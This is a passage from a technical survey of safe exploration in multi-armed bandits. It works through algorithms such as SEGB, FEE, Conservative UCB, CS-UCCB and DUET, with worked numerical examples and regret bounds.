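Bahar and colleagues bound how much the exploration costs. Let H be the size of the lowest mean among the bad arms, and let δ be a lower bound on the positive reward that the planner uses for its Bernoulli trials. Each trial reveals a new arm with probability at least δ / (δ + H), so the planner waits at most 1 + H/δ rounds on average for each arm. None of these rounds has a negative expected reward, because each one is safe. For a long enough horizon T, SEGB therefore earns at least

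1 − K · (1 + H/δ) / T

of what the best safe algorithm earns.

With the example's four arms and a known reward of 1.5, exploration takes at most 4 × (1 + 2/1.5), or about 9.3, rounds on average. Over 1,000 rounds, exploring reduces the total reward by less than 1% of the best possible total. If the known reward is only 0.01, the bound rises to 804 rounds, which is most of a 1,000-round horizon but less than 0.1% of a million rounds.

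In the 2020 bound, δ depends on rewards that the planner does not know in advance. The 2025 version replaces 1/δ with its average over the prior, where δ is now the highest positive reward among the good arms. This gives a useful guarantee when rewards are whole numbers, since a positive reward is then at least 1. But if rewards can be arbitrarily close to 0, as with a truncated normal distribution, the average of 1/δ can be infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee for any horizon. The algorithm still approaches the best safe average reward, because very small positive rewards are rare.

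SEGB can also waste rounds when the horizon is short. Suppose that the planner has a known reward of 1.5 and only C left to try, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Giving C to one person lowers that person's expected reward by 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. C's reward exceeds 1.5 less than 1% of the time, so the average gain for each later person is only about 0.002. The trial is worthwhile only if at least about 1,250 more people will arrive, but SEGB tries C however many remain. Bahar and colleagues leave the best policy for a finite horizon open, except when rewards can take only two values, one positive and one negative. In that case, a version of SEGB that stops exploring once it finds the higher value is exactly optimal if the horizon is long enough.

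The bound compares SEGB with the best safe algorithm, which may itself never find the best arm. In the example with a standard deviation of 4, even the optimal order misses a positive arm in about 2% of cases, and the planner then uses the safe arm forever. The optimal order reduces the long-run loss, but requiring safety in every round can still prevent good performance in the limit.

### What does the result depend on?

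The planner can track its progress with a list of untried arms only because rewards are static, so one trial reveals everything about an arm. Bernoulli trials also depend on this, since an arm known to give a reward of 1.5 must give 1.5 every time. With noisy rewards, a good first result may be luck, and an arm that seemed good enough to offset others may later look worse than the safe arm. Both versions of the paper note that the definition of safety extends to noisy rewards, but they leave an algorithm for that case to future work.

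The algorithm assumes that the priors are known. The planner uses their means to calculate the safe weights, so an error in a mean can make a round unsafe. If the true mean of C is −1.5 instead of −1, the first portfolio in the example has an expected reward of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1.5 = −1/3. The rule never directly uses the rest of each distribution, although the proof requires the bad arms to be in stochastic order.

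The model assumes that the arms are independent, so the planner keeps using the original means of the untried arms, whatever it has seen from the others. If A and C were similar drugs and A did badly, the planner should also expect less of C, and a portfolio of B and C that was safe under the original means may no longer be safe. The state would then have to include the observed rewards as well as the list of untried arms.

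A known safe arm gives the planner something to offer when it has run out of good arms, and its value is the standard that every portfolio must meet. In the 2025 version, Bahar and colleagues say that their results also hold, with minor changes, if the safe arm's reward is random and bounded. They call it the default arm, meaning the one that people would use without the planner's advice, and they call the safety requirement individual rationality. They also add a version of the algorithm for people who are free to ignore its recommendations. In that version, they assume that the default arm has an uncertain reward and the highest mean of all the arms.

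The proof assumes that the bad arms are stochastically ordered, but it uses this assumption only to decide which bad arm to try first. The Equivalence Lemma and the reduction to pairs don't depend on it. Without it, the planner can still find the best policy by searching through all the sets of untried arms, but the simple rule can fail.

To see how, suppose the example has no B and the other arms have different distributions with the same means. A is worth 5 or −1, with equal probability. C is worth 1 with probability 1/4 and −5/3 otherwise. D is worth 10 or −14, with equal probability. The means are still 2, −1 and −2, so the rule starts with C.

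If A is worth 5, the planner eventually reveals every arm in either order. If A is worth −1, a planner that starts with C tries D with probability 5/12, either by drawing it after C or by finding that C is worth 1 and using C for Bernoulli trials. A planner that starts with D tries it with probability 1/2. Starting with D lowers the chance of trying C, but the higher chance of trying D matters more because only D can be worth 10. The long-run average reward over all cases is about 5.02 if the planner starts with D and 4.83 if it starts with C.

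The mean determines how likely the planner is to get to try an arm, but the planner also needs to consider how likely the arm is to be positive and how high a reward it could lead to. Under a stochastic order, all of these give the same ranking. Bahar and colleagues conjecture that, without one, the planner should start with the bad arm that has the highest value of

P(X > 0) · E[M | X > 0] / |μ|,

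where X is the arm's reward, μ is its mean, and M is the highest reward among all the untried arms, including this one. In the modified example, this score is 1.625 for C and 2.5 for D, so it correctly puts D first. The 2020 paper proves that the score gives the best order when there is only one good arm. With more than one, the conjecture remains unproven, and the 2025 version describes it as unclear whether any such score exists.

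## How strict can the promise to each person be before learning stops?

SEGB relies on a safe arm whose value the planner knows from the start, but people who use a recommendation service often have no such option. A driver without a navigation app would take her usual road, and she cannot be sure how fast it is today. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues therefore compare each person's round with a default arm, the one she would choose if the service did not exist. Agents know the priors but none of the earlier results, so their default is the arm with the highest prior mean.

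The rest of the model is as before, except that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to H. Agents follow every recommendation, perhaps because they don't know all the options or because working out the averages is too much trouble. (The same paper has a version of its algorithm, IC-FEE, for agents who may refuse.)

The default arm has a higher prior average than any other arm, so a planner that promises each agent at least the default's expected reward must give the first agent the default arm. Her reward reveals the arm's true value, which becomes the standard for everyone after her. The planner has plenty of room to explore if that value is low, but may have none if it is high.

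### What can the planner promise?

Bahar and colleagues consider a range of promises. At one end, the planner promises nothing, so it can try every arm once and then use the best.

At the other end the planner acts as a delegate, which means that it does for each agent what she would do herself if she had all of its information. With p_i as the probability of drawing arm i, and I_t as the planner's knowledge before round t, a delegate's portfolio must satisfy

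p₁ · E[X₁ | I_t] + … + p_K · E[X_K | I_t] ≥ E[X_i | I_t], for every arm i.

This is the fiduciary standard described earlier, under which the planner exploits in every round. Bahar and colleagues accept that a weaker standard may not be possible in fields such as banking and health care.

Ex-ante individual rationality (EAIR) compares the portfolio with the default arm alone, which we number 1:

p₁ · E[X₁ | I_t] + … + p_K · E[X_K | I_t] ≥ E[X₁ | I_t].

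This is invariable safety with the default arm as the baseline. Ex-post individual rationality (EPIR) applies the same comparison to each arm in the lottery:

E[X_i | I_t] ≥ E[X₁ | I_t], for every arm i with p_i > 0.

A delegate always satisfies EPIR, because every arm it might draw is the best available. Any planner that satisfies EPIR also satisfies EAIR. A stricter promise therefore can't raise the long-run average reward.

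The constraint described in the paper's abstract is EPIR, under which the planner never recommends an action that it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the agent would get alone. The main algorithm satisfies only EAIR, so it sometimes recommends such an action, provided the action was drawn from a lottery whose expected reward is at least what the agent would get alone.

### An example with three arms

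Bahar and colleagues illustrate the promises with three arms. The default arm is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second arm any from 0 to 20, and the third any from 0 to 10. Their prior averages are 15, 10 and 5.

The first agent gets the default arm. Suppose it turns out to be worth 8. The second arm, with an average of 10, now looks better than the default, while the third, with an average of 5, looks worse. Under EAIR, the planner can combine the two. If w is the weight on the third arm, the portfolio must satisfy

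10 · (1 − w) + 5 · w ≥ 8,

so w can be at most 0.4. Under EPIR, the planner may try the second arm but never the third. This remains true even if the second arm turns out to be worth 9, since a good result elsewhere does nothing to raise the third arm's own average. A planner under EAIR could use that 9 to pay for further attempts at the third arm.

What the planner may try depends on the default arm's value in the following way.

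| Default arm's value | Probability | EAIR | EPIR | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6/31 | Both other arms | Both other arms | The second arm, then the third if nothing so far is worth more than 5 |
| 6 to 9 | 4/31 | The second arm, and the third in a lottery | The second arm only | The second arm only |
| 10 | 1/31 | The second arm, and the third if the second is worth more than 10 | The second arm only | The second arm only |
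| 11 to 30 | 20/31 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

EAIR and EPIR differ only when the default arm is worth between 6 and 10, and a delegate differs from EPIR only when the default is worth 5 or less. Suppose the default is worth 3 and the second arm turns out to be worth 7. Under EPIR, the planner may still try the third arm, because its average of 5 is higher than the default's 3. A delegate stops exploring, because it could give the agent the second arm's 7 instead.

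In about 65% of cases, the default arm is worth more than 10 and no promise allows any exploration. The second arm may still be better. If the default is worth 12, for example, the second arm beats it with probability 8/21, or 38%, but its average is 10 and the planner has nothing to offset the expected loss from trying it.

Over all cases, the best long-run average reward is 17.53 with no promise, 17.27 under EAIR, 17.26 under EPIR and 17.24 for a delegate, compared with 15 for giving everyone the default arm. Even the strictest promise lowers this reward by less than 2%. Almost all of the difference between EAIR and no promise comes from cases where the default arm is worth between 11 and 20, which rules out trying a second arm that might be better. The lottery adds little in this example because the third arm is never worth more than 10.

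### How does the FEE algorithm work?

The best planner under EPIR is simple. It tries the default arm, discards every arm whose prior average is below the default arm's observed value, tries the remaining arms in any order, and then uses the best one it found. EAIR is harder because the planner again has to decide which arms to combine. Bahar and colleagues solve the EAIR problem with an algorithm called Fiduciary Explore & Exploit (FEE).

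FEE has three phases. In the first, it gives the default arm to the first agent and then follows a plan for trying the others. Each portfolio in the plan is a single arm or a pair of arms. A pair usually combines an arm that looks better than the default with one that looks worse, and puts as much weight on the worse arm as EAIR allows. The lottery always picks an untried arm, so this phase lasts at most K rounds.

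The phase ends when FEE has found an arm better than the default, or when no permissible portfolio remains. In slides from January 2020, Bahar and colleagues call these outcomes "jackpot" and "failure". After a failure, everyone gets the default arm from then on. After a jackpot, FEE moves to its second phase and runs Bernoulli trials with the better arm, as SEGB does, until it has tried every arm that might be even better. In the third phase, it gives everyone the best arm it has found.

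The paper gives an example of one run with four arms. Their rewards are uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to 40, 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, so their prior averages are 20, 15, 10 and 5. Their true values, which the planner doesn't know, are 6, 3, 7 and 2.

1. The first agent gets the default arm, which is worth 6. The second and third arms now look better than the default, and the fourth looks worse.
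2. FEE mixes the second arm with the fourth. The weights are 0.1 and 0.9, because 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. The lottery picks the second arm, which is worth 3.
3. FEE mixes the third arm with the fourth. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The lottery picks the third arm, which is worth 7.
4. Since 7 is more than 6, the second phase begins. FEE mixes the third arm with the fourth again, now with equal weights, because 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. It repeats this lottery until it draws the fourth arm, which is worth 2.
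5. Everyone after that gets the third arm.

The lotteries in steps 2 and 3 would both avoid the fourth arm only 2% of the time, but this run shows all three phases. If the default is worth 6, FEE has only about a 0.15% chance of getting stuck before it can try the fourth arm, because both lotteries must avoid that arm and the second and third arms must both be worth 6 or less.

FEE finds its plan by dynamic programming, which is the backward search from the smallest sets of untried arms that we met earlier. The planner doesn't have to solve a separate problem for every possible history. As long as the first phase continues, nothing that it has tried is better than the default, so the exact values of those other arms can't affect the final reward. It only needs to know which arms are untried and what the default is worth. That leaves about 2^K · H situations, each with about K² possible pairs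 and up to H + 1 possible rewards for the next arm, for a total running time of order

2^K · K² · H².

With K = H = 10, the calculation takes about ten million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. With 30 arms, it takes about 10¹⁴ steps. Bahar and colleagues expect the number of arms to be small, and the planner can do the calculation before the first agent arrives. Their slides list finding a running time polynomial in K and H as an open problem. They later developed a rule that always uses the best of the bad arms, and it runs in polynomial time when the bad arms are stochastically ordered.

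### How close does FEE come to the best possible result?

FEE's average reward per agent falls short of the best that any EAIR planner can achieve by at most an amount of order

K · H² / n,

where n is the number of agents. The first phase takes at most K rounds. In the second, the better arm beats the default by at least 1, because rewards are whole numbers, and it beats the untried arm's average by at most H. Each lottery therefore picks the untried arm with probability at least 1/H, and FEE needs at most H rounds on average for each arm. That makes K + K · H rounds of exploration on average, each of which costs at most H compared with the best arm.

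For K = H = 10, exploration takes at most 110 rounds and the total loss is at most 1,100. Averaged over 100,000 agents, that is at most 0.011 each, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Bahar and colleagues also prove that no EAIR planner can do better in the long run. They use much the same comparison with an idealised problem as they do for SEGB.

### What does each promise cost?

The bound describes how quickly FEE approaches the best EAIR result, but that result may be far below what a planner could achieve with no promise. For each pair of neighbouring promises, Bahar and colleagues construct a problem where the stricter promise substantially lowers the best long-run average reward. They measure the reduction as the ratio between the best rewards under the two promises.

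| Comparison | Ratio is at least | Formula with K = H = 10 | Actual ratio in the constructed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise against EAIR | H · (1 − e^(−K/H)) | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| EAIR against EPIR | (H + 2)/3 · (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H)) | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| EPIR against a delegate | H/3 · (1 − e^(−(K−2)/H)) | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The constructed problems show that the loss can be this large, but it might be larger in other problems. The ratios can't be multiplied together because they come from three different problems.

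All three problems contain long shots, which are arms worth 10 with probability just below 1/10 and worth nothing otherwise, so their average value is just below 1. A single long shot will probably be worth nothing, but if the planner can try eight or nine, it will probably find one worth 10.

In the first problem, the default arm is always worth 1. Each of the other nine arms has a 10% chance of being worth 10, but its average is below 1. Under EAIR, the planner can't try any of them because it has no arm with an average above 1 to balance them with, so everyone gets 1 forever. With no promise, the planner finds an arm worth 10 with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, and the long-run average is about 6.5.

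The second problem adds an arm valuable enough to offset the risk of trying the long shots. The default is worth 1 with probability just under 8/9 and 10 otherwise, the second arm is always worth 2, and the other eight are long shots. If the default is worth 1, a planner under EAIR can mix the second arm with each long shot in turn and ends up with an average of about 6.6. Under EPIR, it may not try the long shots, so it gets only 2. Including the cases where the default is worth 10, the averages are 6.9 under EAIR and 2.9 under EPIR.

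(The printed proof for this problem leaves out a factor of 1 − 1/(H − 1). The formula still holds for K = H = 10, but with 30 arms and H = 10 the constructed problem has a ratio of about 3.3, not the 3.8 that the formula gives.)

In the third problem, the default is worth 0 or 2 with almost equal probability, the second arm is always worth 1, and there are again eight long shots. If the default is worth 0, every arm satisfies EPIR, so the planner can try them all and averages about 6.1. A delegate takes the certain 1, which is very slightly better than a long shot's average, and never tries anything else. Over both cases, the planner averages 4.1 and the delegate 1.5.

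The people who would have to explore in these problems would give up almost nothing. If each of the nine long shots in the first problem has an average of 0.999, the nine people who try them each lose 0.001 in expectation, while everyone after them gains about 5.5 on average. EAIR forbids any expected loss, even one this small, no matter how many later people would benefit.

The cumulative and per-round constraints that we met earlier do have such a tolerance, the allowance α. If EAIR had one too, a planner with a default worth d could mix it with any arm whose average μ is lower, as long as the weight on that arm was at most

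α · d / (d − μ).

This weight is positive for any α above zero and any default worth more than 0. Because rewards are static, the planner could repeat the lottery until it had tried every arm, so even a tiny allowance would eventually remove the whole long-run loss, though this might take a long time. With an allowance of 1%, a default worth 8 and an arm that averages 5, the weight is about 2.7%, or roughly one trial every 37 rounds.

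The cost of EAIR can also be small without any allowance. Bahar and colleagues consider a case where every arm is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to H, except that the default is very slightly better on average. Half the time, the default is worth no more than about H/2. The other arms then look at least as good, so the planner can try them all by themselves. The other half of the time, it has to stay with the default, but the default is then worth about 3H/4 on average. With many arms, the best arm is worth nearly H, so the long-run average under EAIR is about

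1/2 · H + 1/2 · 3H/4 = 7H/8.

The ratio between no promise and EAIR is therefore at most 8/7. EPIR does equally well in this case, because the other arms have the same average and the planner has no use for a lottery between them. A delegate does worse, averaging only about 3H/4, because it stops at the first arm worth more than H/2.

This case is favourable because every other arm can be tried if the default is disappointing, and a default that rules them out is already good. In the first bad problem, the default is always just good enough to rule out the long shots, even though they might be worth much more.

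### Is invariable safety the strictest constraint that allows learning?

In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar and colleagues call their requirement "perhaps the strictest safety constraint that nevertheless allows learning". They say that legal responsibilities such as fiduciary duty allow no learning.

Their own work on EPIR, which was already in the slides five months earlier, shows that this is an overstatement. EPIR forbids every arm that looks worse than the baseline, but the planner can still learn about all the others. In the three-arm example, the planner may try the second arm whenever the default is worth 10 or less, which happens in 11 of 31 cases. Even a delegate learns something there, since it tries another arm whenever the current one's reward is low enough, and it ends up with 17.24 instead of 15.

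The claim is more plausible if "learning" means learning about arms that look worse than the baseline. EPIR and the delegate standard rule this out, while invariable safety and EAIR allow it if the planner can balance those arms with better-looking ones. But stricter requirements than EAIR could allow it too. For instance, a planner could satisfy EAIR and also put at most 5% weight on any arm that looks worse than the default. Once it had found an arm better than the default, it could still try every other arm eventually, although each would take at least 20 rounds on average.

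## Can every round be safe when rewards are noisy and no prior is known?

SEGB works only if each arm's prior average is known and a single trial reveals an arm's value. A doctor testing a new drug may have no reliable prior, and she can learn little about the drug's cure rate from one recovery. But she usually has an established treatment with a long record. Much of the research on safe exploration therefore uses the established option as the baseline and confidence intervals in place of the prior.

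A confidence interval is a range that contains an arm's true average with high probability. In their simplest version, Wu and colleagues take the observed average after s trials, plus or minus

√(2 log(K · s³ / δ) / s),

where K is the number of new arms and the noise is no wider than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, these ranges are correct for every arm and every round at once. For one new arm and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.4 after one trial, 0.58 after 100 and 0.08 after 10,000.

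To be safe, the planner assumes that each arm's true average is at the lower end of its interval. For an untried arm, this is the lowest possible reward. Suppose it is 0, while the baseline is worth 0.5 and every round has a floor of 0.45. The planner may try an arm only after showing that it meets the floor, but it cannot show this for an untried arm without trying it. If the arms have nothing in common and the floor applies to each arm by itself, exploration can never begin.

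### Saving up for the first trial

A cumulative constraint avoids this deadlock, because earlier rounds can pay for a trial. Wu and colleagues build on a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round, UCB chooses the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, either because the arm has done well or because the planner has hardly tried it. Their version, Conservative UCB, first checks whether the budget can cover that choice. It adds up the lower ends for all the arms used so far, including the proposed one, and goes ahead only if

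ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · b,

where ℓ_s is the current lower end for the arm used in round s. Otherwise it uses the baseline, whose lower end is simply its known average b.

If b = 0.5, α = 0.1 and there is one new arm whose reward could be 0, then after t − 1 baseline rounds the left side is 0.5 · (t − 1) and the right side is 0.45 · t. The test first succeeds at t = 10, so nine people receive the baseline and the tenth receives the new arm.

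The second trial comes in round 20. Even if the tenth person's reward was 1, a single result leaves the lower end at 0, so the planner needs nine more baseline rounds. It keeps giving the new arm to every tenth person until the lower end rises above 0. If the observed average stays at 0.6, this takes 93 trials, or 930 rounds. The planner then values all the earlier trials at the new lower end, so it can use the new arm more often. By about round 2,100, it has used the baseline roughly 1,470 times and no longer needs it. Each baseline round earned 0.1 less on average than the new arm would have, so the constraint adds about 147 to the total regret.

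More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

√(T · K · L) + K · L / (α · b),

where L grows like log T. The first term is the regret that UCB would have anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. The price stays low because UCB soon stops choosing arms that are clearly bad, while arms that are better than the baseline add to the budget. It is lower still if the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm, since falling back on it then costs little.

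A simpler plan, called BudgetFirst, is to use the baseline until the budget covers the worst total regret that ordinary UCB could have afterwards. In the example, each baseline round adds only 0.05 to the budget, so if UCB's worst regret is 5,000, the company has to wait 100,000 rounds before it starts learning. BudgetFirst multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(α · b), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it.

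Wu and colleagues also show that a better algorithm could not do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm that meets the constraint in expectation, there is a problem on which its regret is at least

max{ K / ((16e + 8) · α · b), √(K · T) / √(16e + 8) }.

With four new arms, a baseline of 0.5 and a million rounds, the second term is about 279. The first is 1.6 when α is 10%, and it exceeds the second only when α is below about 0.06%. The theorem requires the constraint to hold only at the end of the run, so checking it in every round does not worsen the worst-case rate by more than a logarithmic factor. In practice, checking every round slows the algorithm down because the planner cannot explore freely at the start.

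If the baseline's value isn't known in advance, the planner can estimate it from the baseline rounds and use the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval wherever a higher value would make the test harder to pass. This doesn't change the order of the regret.

A company that has to pay its bills may care more about the money it has received than about the arms' true averages. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) applies the constraint to actual rewards, and its algorithm, GenCB, meets it with certainty. Before each trial, GenCB checks that the total would still be high enough if the reward were 0. In the example, its first trial also comes in round 10. But if that trial yields 1, the total is 5.5, and GenCB may use the new arm again in rounds 11 and 12, whatever round 11 yields. A lucky reward counts immediately because the constraint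 doesn't involve the arm's true average. GenCB needs a baseline with a known constant reward, or at least a known positive minimum.

Kazerouni and colleagues extend the cumulative method to linear rewards. Each option has a list of d features, such as an advertisement's topic and its match with the visitor, and the option's average reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for every option, so a click on one advertisement tells the planner something about the others. The planner keeps a confidence region for the weights. It chooses the most promising option only if the running total would meet the constraint under the least favourable weights in the region. For a fixed δ, the number of baseline rounds has a limit that does not depend on the horizon. (If δ shrinks as the horizon grows, as it often does in this literature, the limit rises slowly.)

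### Using known safe actions to find others

Linear rewards also make per-round safety possible, because the planner can learn about an untried action from similar ones. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019), by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, puts an upper limit on a quantity, such as harm, that is a linear function of the action with unknown weights. The planner starts with actions that are safe for every possible value of the weights and uses the results to find more safe actions.

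For example, suppose a drug's average harm is its dose times an unknown strength, known only to be at most 2, and the average harm must not exceed 1. Any dose up to 0.5 is then safe. If tests at these doses show that the strength is at most 1.25, doses up to 0.8 are safe too. The planner can learn this without trying an unsafe dose.

If higher doses work better and the true strength is 1, the best permissible dose is 1. The planner can approach this dose but never reach it, because the upper end of its interval for the strength stays above 1. The regret bound therefore depends on where the best action lies within the safe set, as Moradipari and colleagues point out. Their own floor is easier to satisfy in this respect. The best action is at least as good as the baseline, so it exceeds a floor of 90% of the baseline by enough for the planner to eventually confirm that it is safe.

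At the start, though, the planner may not be able to show that any action other than the baseline meets the floor. Moradipari and colleagues adopt an idea from Khezeli and Bitar and blend the baseline action with a small random part. If x_b is the baseline action, ζ is a random direction of length 1 and ρ is the size of the random part, the planner uses

(1 − ρ) · x_b + ρ · ζ.

Let r be the baseline's average reward, and let S be a known upper limit on the length of the vector of unknown weights. In the worst case, ζ points in exactly the wrong direction and contributes −S. The blend's average reward is therefore at least (1 − ρ) · r − ρ · S, and it meets the floor if

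(1 − ρ) · r − ρ · S ≥ (1 − α) · r.

We can subtract r from both sides and rearrange to get

ρ ≤ α · r / (r + S).

For r = 0.5, α = 0.1 and S = 1, the random part can be at most 1/30 of the action. The worst possible average reward is then 29/30 × 0.5 − 1/30 × 1 = 0.45, which equals the floor.

This calculation needs no prior, but it needs a correct S. If the true length of the weights were 2, the same blend could have an average reward as low as 0.417. The method also assumes that rewards are linear and that the planner knows how wide the noise can be and can adjust an action slightly in any direction.

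Because the direction changes at random from round to round, the planner gradually learns about all the weights. Once the confidence region is small enough, the planner switches to a form of Thompson sampling. It draws weights at random near its estimate and chooses the best action for them among those that meet the floor for every set of weights in the region. The planner uses the blend in at most about log T rounds, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound for their algorithm was about √T. Total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

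A small allowance still makes learning slow. The bound on the number of blended rounds can grow like 1/α⁴, so halving α can multiply it by 16. In a simulation with α = 0.2 and a baseline of 0.5, the floor was 0.4. The expected reward started around 0.475, stayed above the floor throughout the first 3,000 rounds, and rose as the estimates improved.

### Should everyone get a little of the unknown, or a few people all of it?

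Instead of blending, the planner could use a lottery that gives the baseline with probability 29/30 and the full random action ζ with probability 1/30. The expected reward is the same, so the lottery meets the same floor.

The planner learns about 30 times as fast from the lottery as from the blend. When a planner estimates linear effects, the information from a trial grows with the square of the change it makes, so the blend's change of 1/30 gives only 1/900 as much information as a full trial. The lottery produces a full trial once in 30 rounds on average. However, it gives one person in 30 an action whose average reward could be as low as −1, while the blend keeps everyone's average at 0.45 or more.

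A lottery also works where blending is impossible, as with roads, even if the planner knows nothing at all about the new arm. With a baseline of 0.5, a floor of 0.45 and a lowest possible reward of 0, the weight w on the new arm must satisfy

(1 − w) · 0.5 + w · 0 ≥ 0.45,

so w can be up to 0.1. Each person can have a 10% chance of getting the new arm from the first round. On average, the planner tries the arm as often as Conservative UCB does at first, but everyone shares the risk equally. This lottery also meets the floor with certainty, since it depends only on the lowest possible reward. The planner needs confidence intervals only when it wants to raise the weight.

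Without the allowance α, the weight would be zero. Bahar and colleagues can require the full baseline in every round because, under their prior, some untried arms are better than the baseline on average.

In the 2026 revision of *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan use lotteries when people differ. One of their examples is a trial in which the planner knows each patient's characteristics before choosing a dose. The treatment's benefit is the reward, and an adverse event is the cost. The lottery's expected cost must be at most a limit τ for each patient, so the planner may not offset a high risk for one patient with a low risk for another.

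The allowance here comes from a safe treatment whose known risk is below the limit. Suppose that this risk is 5% and the limit is 10%. A new dose might cause an adverse event in every patient who takes it, so its weight must satisfy

(1 − w) · 0.05 + w · 1 ≤ 0.1,

which allows a weight of about 5.3%. As the planner learns more about the dose's risk for patients like this one, it can raise the weight.

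Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm (CS-UCCB) stays within the limit for every patient in every round and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. One part of the regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the safe treatment's risk and the limit, so halving the gap doubles that part. They give T^(2/3) as the general regret rate for Amani and colleagues' algorithm, which limits the action instead of the lottery. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, although the constants and assumptions differ.

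The result allows nonlinear rewards and costs, but it makes other strong assumptions. The patients must be independent draws from one fixed population. The true reward and cost functions must belong to known classes that a fairly small number of functions can approximate, and any mixture of two possible cost functions must also be a possible cost function. The planner also needs a regression method with a known bound on its error. The paper shows that the mixture assumption, or some other restriction on the costs, is necessary by giving a counterexample in which the class of cost functions is small but sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed.

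### How small can the total loss against the baseline be?

With a 10% allowance, a baseline of 0.5 and a million rounds, the cumulative constraint permits a total shortfall of 50,000. The goal in some recent papers is instead to bound the expected total loss relative to the baseline by a constant or a power of log T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the natural logarithm of T is about 14.

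In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) achieve a loss of order log T with an algorithm called DUET. In one of their examples, the planner chooses a route made up of several roads and observes the delay on each of them. The baseline is a known lottery over routes. It must use every road with positive probability, but it can give the best route zero probability.

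This requirement, called coverage, means that following the baseline produces safe data. If today's routing system already sends some drivers down every road, the planner can learn about every road just by following that system.

DUET mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm's choices, giving them equal weight at first. It keeps a budget for the learner's estimated regret. If the regret exceeds the budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a smaller weight. If the baseline does worse than the best fixed route by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learner's weight. Each increase in weight follows a period in which the learner did better than the baseline, and these gains offset what the learner might lose later.

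Regret against the best fixed route is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the delays after seeing DUET's lottery but before the draw. If the delays are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one route is best, regret grows only as a power of log T. According to the same paper, Müller and colleagues (2025) had already achieved a constant loss against the baseline, but their method requires a known horizon and a baseline that uses every action, here meaning every route.

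Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) give another algorithm, in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, that needs no coverage and limits the loss against the baseline to order log² T. But it assumes that after each round the planner sees how every option would have performed. An investor can get this information by looking up the returns on shares she did not buy, but a doctor cannot observe how her patient would have done on another drug.

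If the planner sees only the results of its own choices and the baseline is a single fixed arm, such a tight limit is very expensive. This follows from the lower bound for conservative bandits. Suppose that the expected total loss against the baseline may not exceed D. That is the same as a cumulative constraint with α = D / (b · T), and the first term of the lower bound becomes

K · T / ((16e + 8) · D), or about K · T / (51 · D).

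If D is constant, this bound grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round does not shrink. With ten new arms and D = 10, there is a problem in which the planner loses about 0.02 per round however long it runs. With a baseline of 0.5 and a long horizon, the theorem applies when D is at least K/2, and a smaller D only makes the constraint stricter. If D grows like log T, the bound is of order T / log T. In their paper on DUET, Hu and colleagues report the same rate for baselines without coverage.

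To see why, suppose a new arm is either 0.05 better or 0.05 worse than the baseline. If it is worse, a limit of D = 10 allows at most 200 trials on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 200 trials has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish the two cases reliably. The planner therefore has to use the arm sparingly in both cases, and if the arm is better, the planner misses out on 0.05 in most rounds.

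### What can one person count on?

Some methods set a minimum expected reward for each person but accept that the planner's recommendations will sometimes fall below it. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) discusses farm trials in which the planner recommends treatments to several farmers over many seasons. Each farmer's expected reward should be at least a fixed share of what the control treatment would give her. The algorithm, Dri-MED, favours treatments that seem to meet this standard, but it can recommend one before there is enough data to be sure.

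The expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of unknown weights, so it grows very slowly, if at all, as the trial goes on. The result assumes that the treatments' average effects stay the same from season to season and only their variability changes. It also counts all violations equally, whether a harvest is expected to fall just below the standard or to fail completely.

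The methods make very different promises to someone who takes part in only one round.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it means for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB and the linear version | The running total of average rewards, with high probability | She may receive an arm worth nothing if earlier rounds have paid for it |
| GenCB | The running total of actual rewards, with certainty | The same |
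| Amani and colleagues | The average harm of each action, with high probability | Her own action is within the limit on average, though her outcome may be worse |
| Baseline with a small random part | The average reward of each action, with high probability | Her own action is nearly as good as the baseline on average |
| CS-UCCB | The expected cost of each lottery, with high probability | Her lottery is within the limit for someone like her, but the action she draws may not be |
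| DUET | The expected total loss against the baseline | Her own round has no floor, and in the first round an untested choice has a 50% weight |
| Dri-MED | The expected number of people below the floor | She has a floor, but she may be one of the exceptions |

In these results, "with high probability" applies to the run as a whole. People's risks are not independent, because the planner uses the same data for all of them. Unlucky early rewards can make a bad action look safe, and the planner may then give that action to many people before new rewards correct the mistake.

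## Why would a self-interested person follow advice to explore?

In most of the algorithms so far, the planner chooses an arm and the agent uses it. But a driver can ignore her navigation app, and a patient can refuse a drug. A planner that can only give advice has to explore so that following the advice is each agent's best choice, as far as she can tell.

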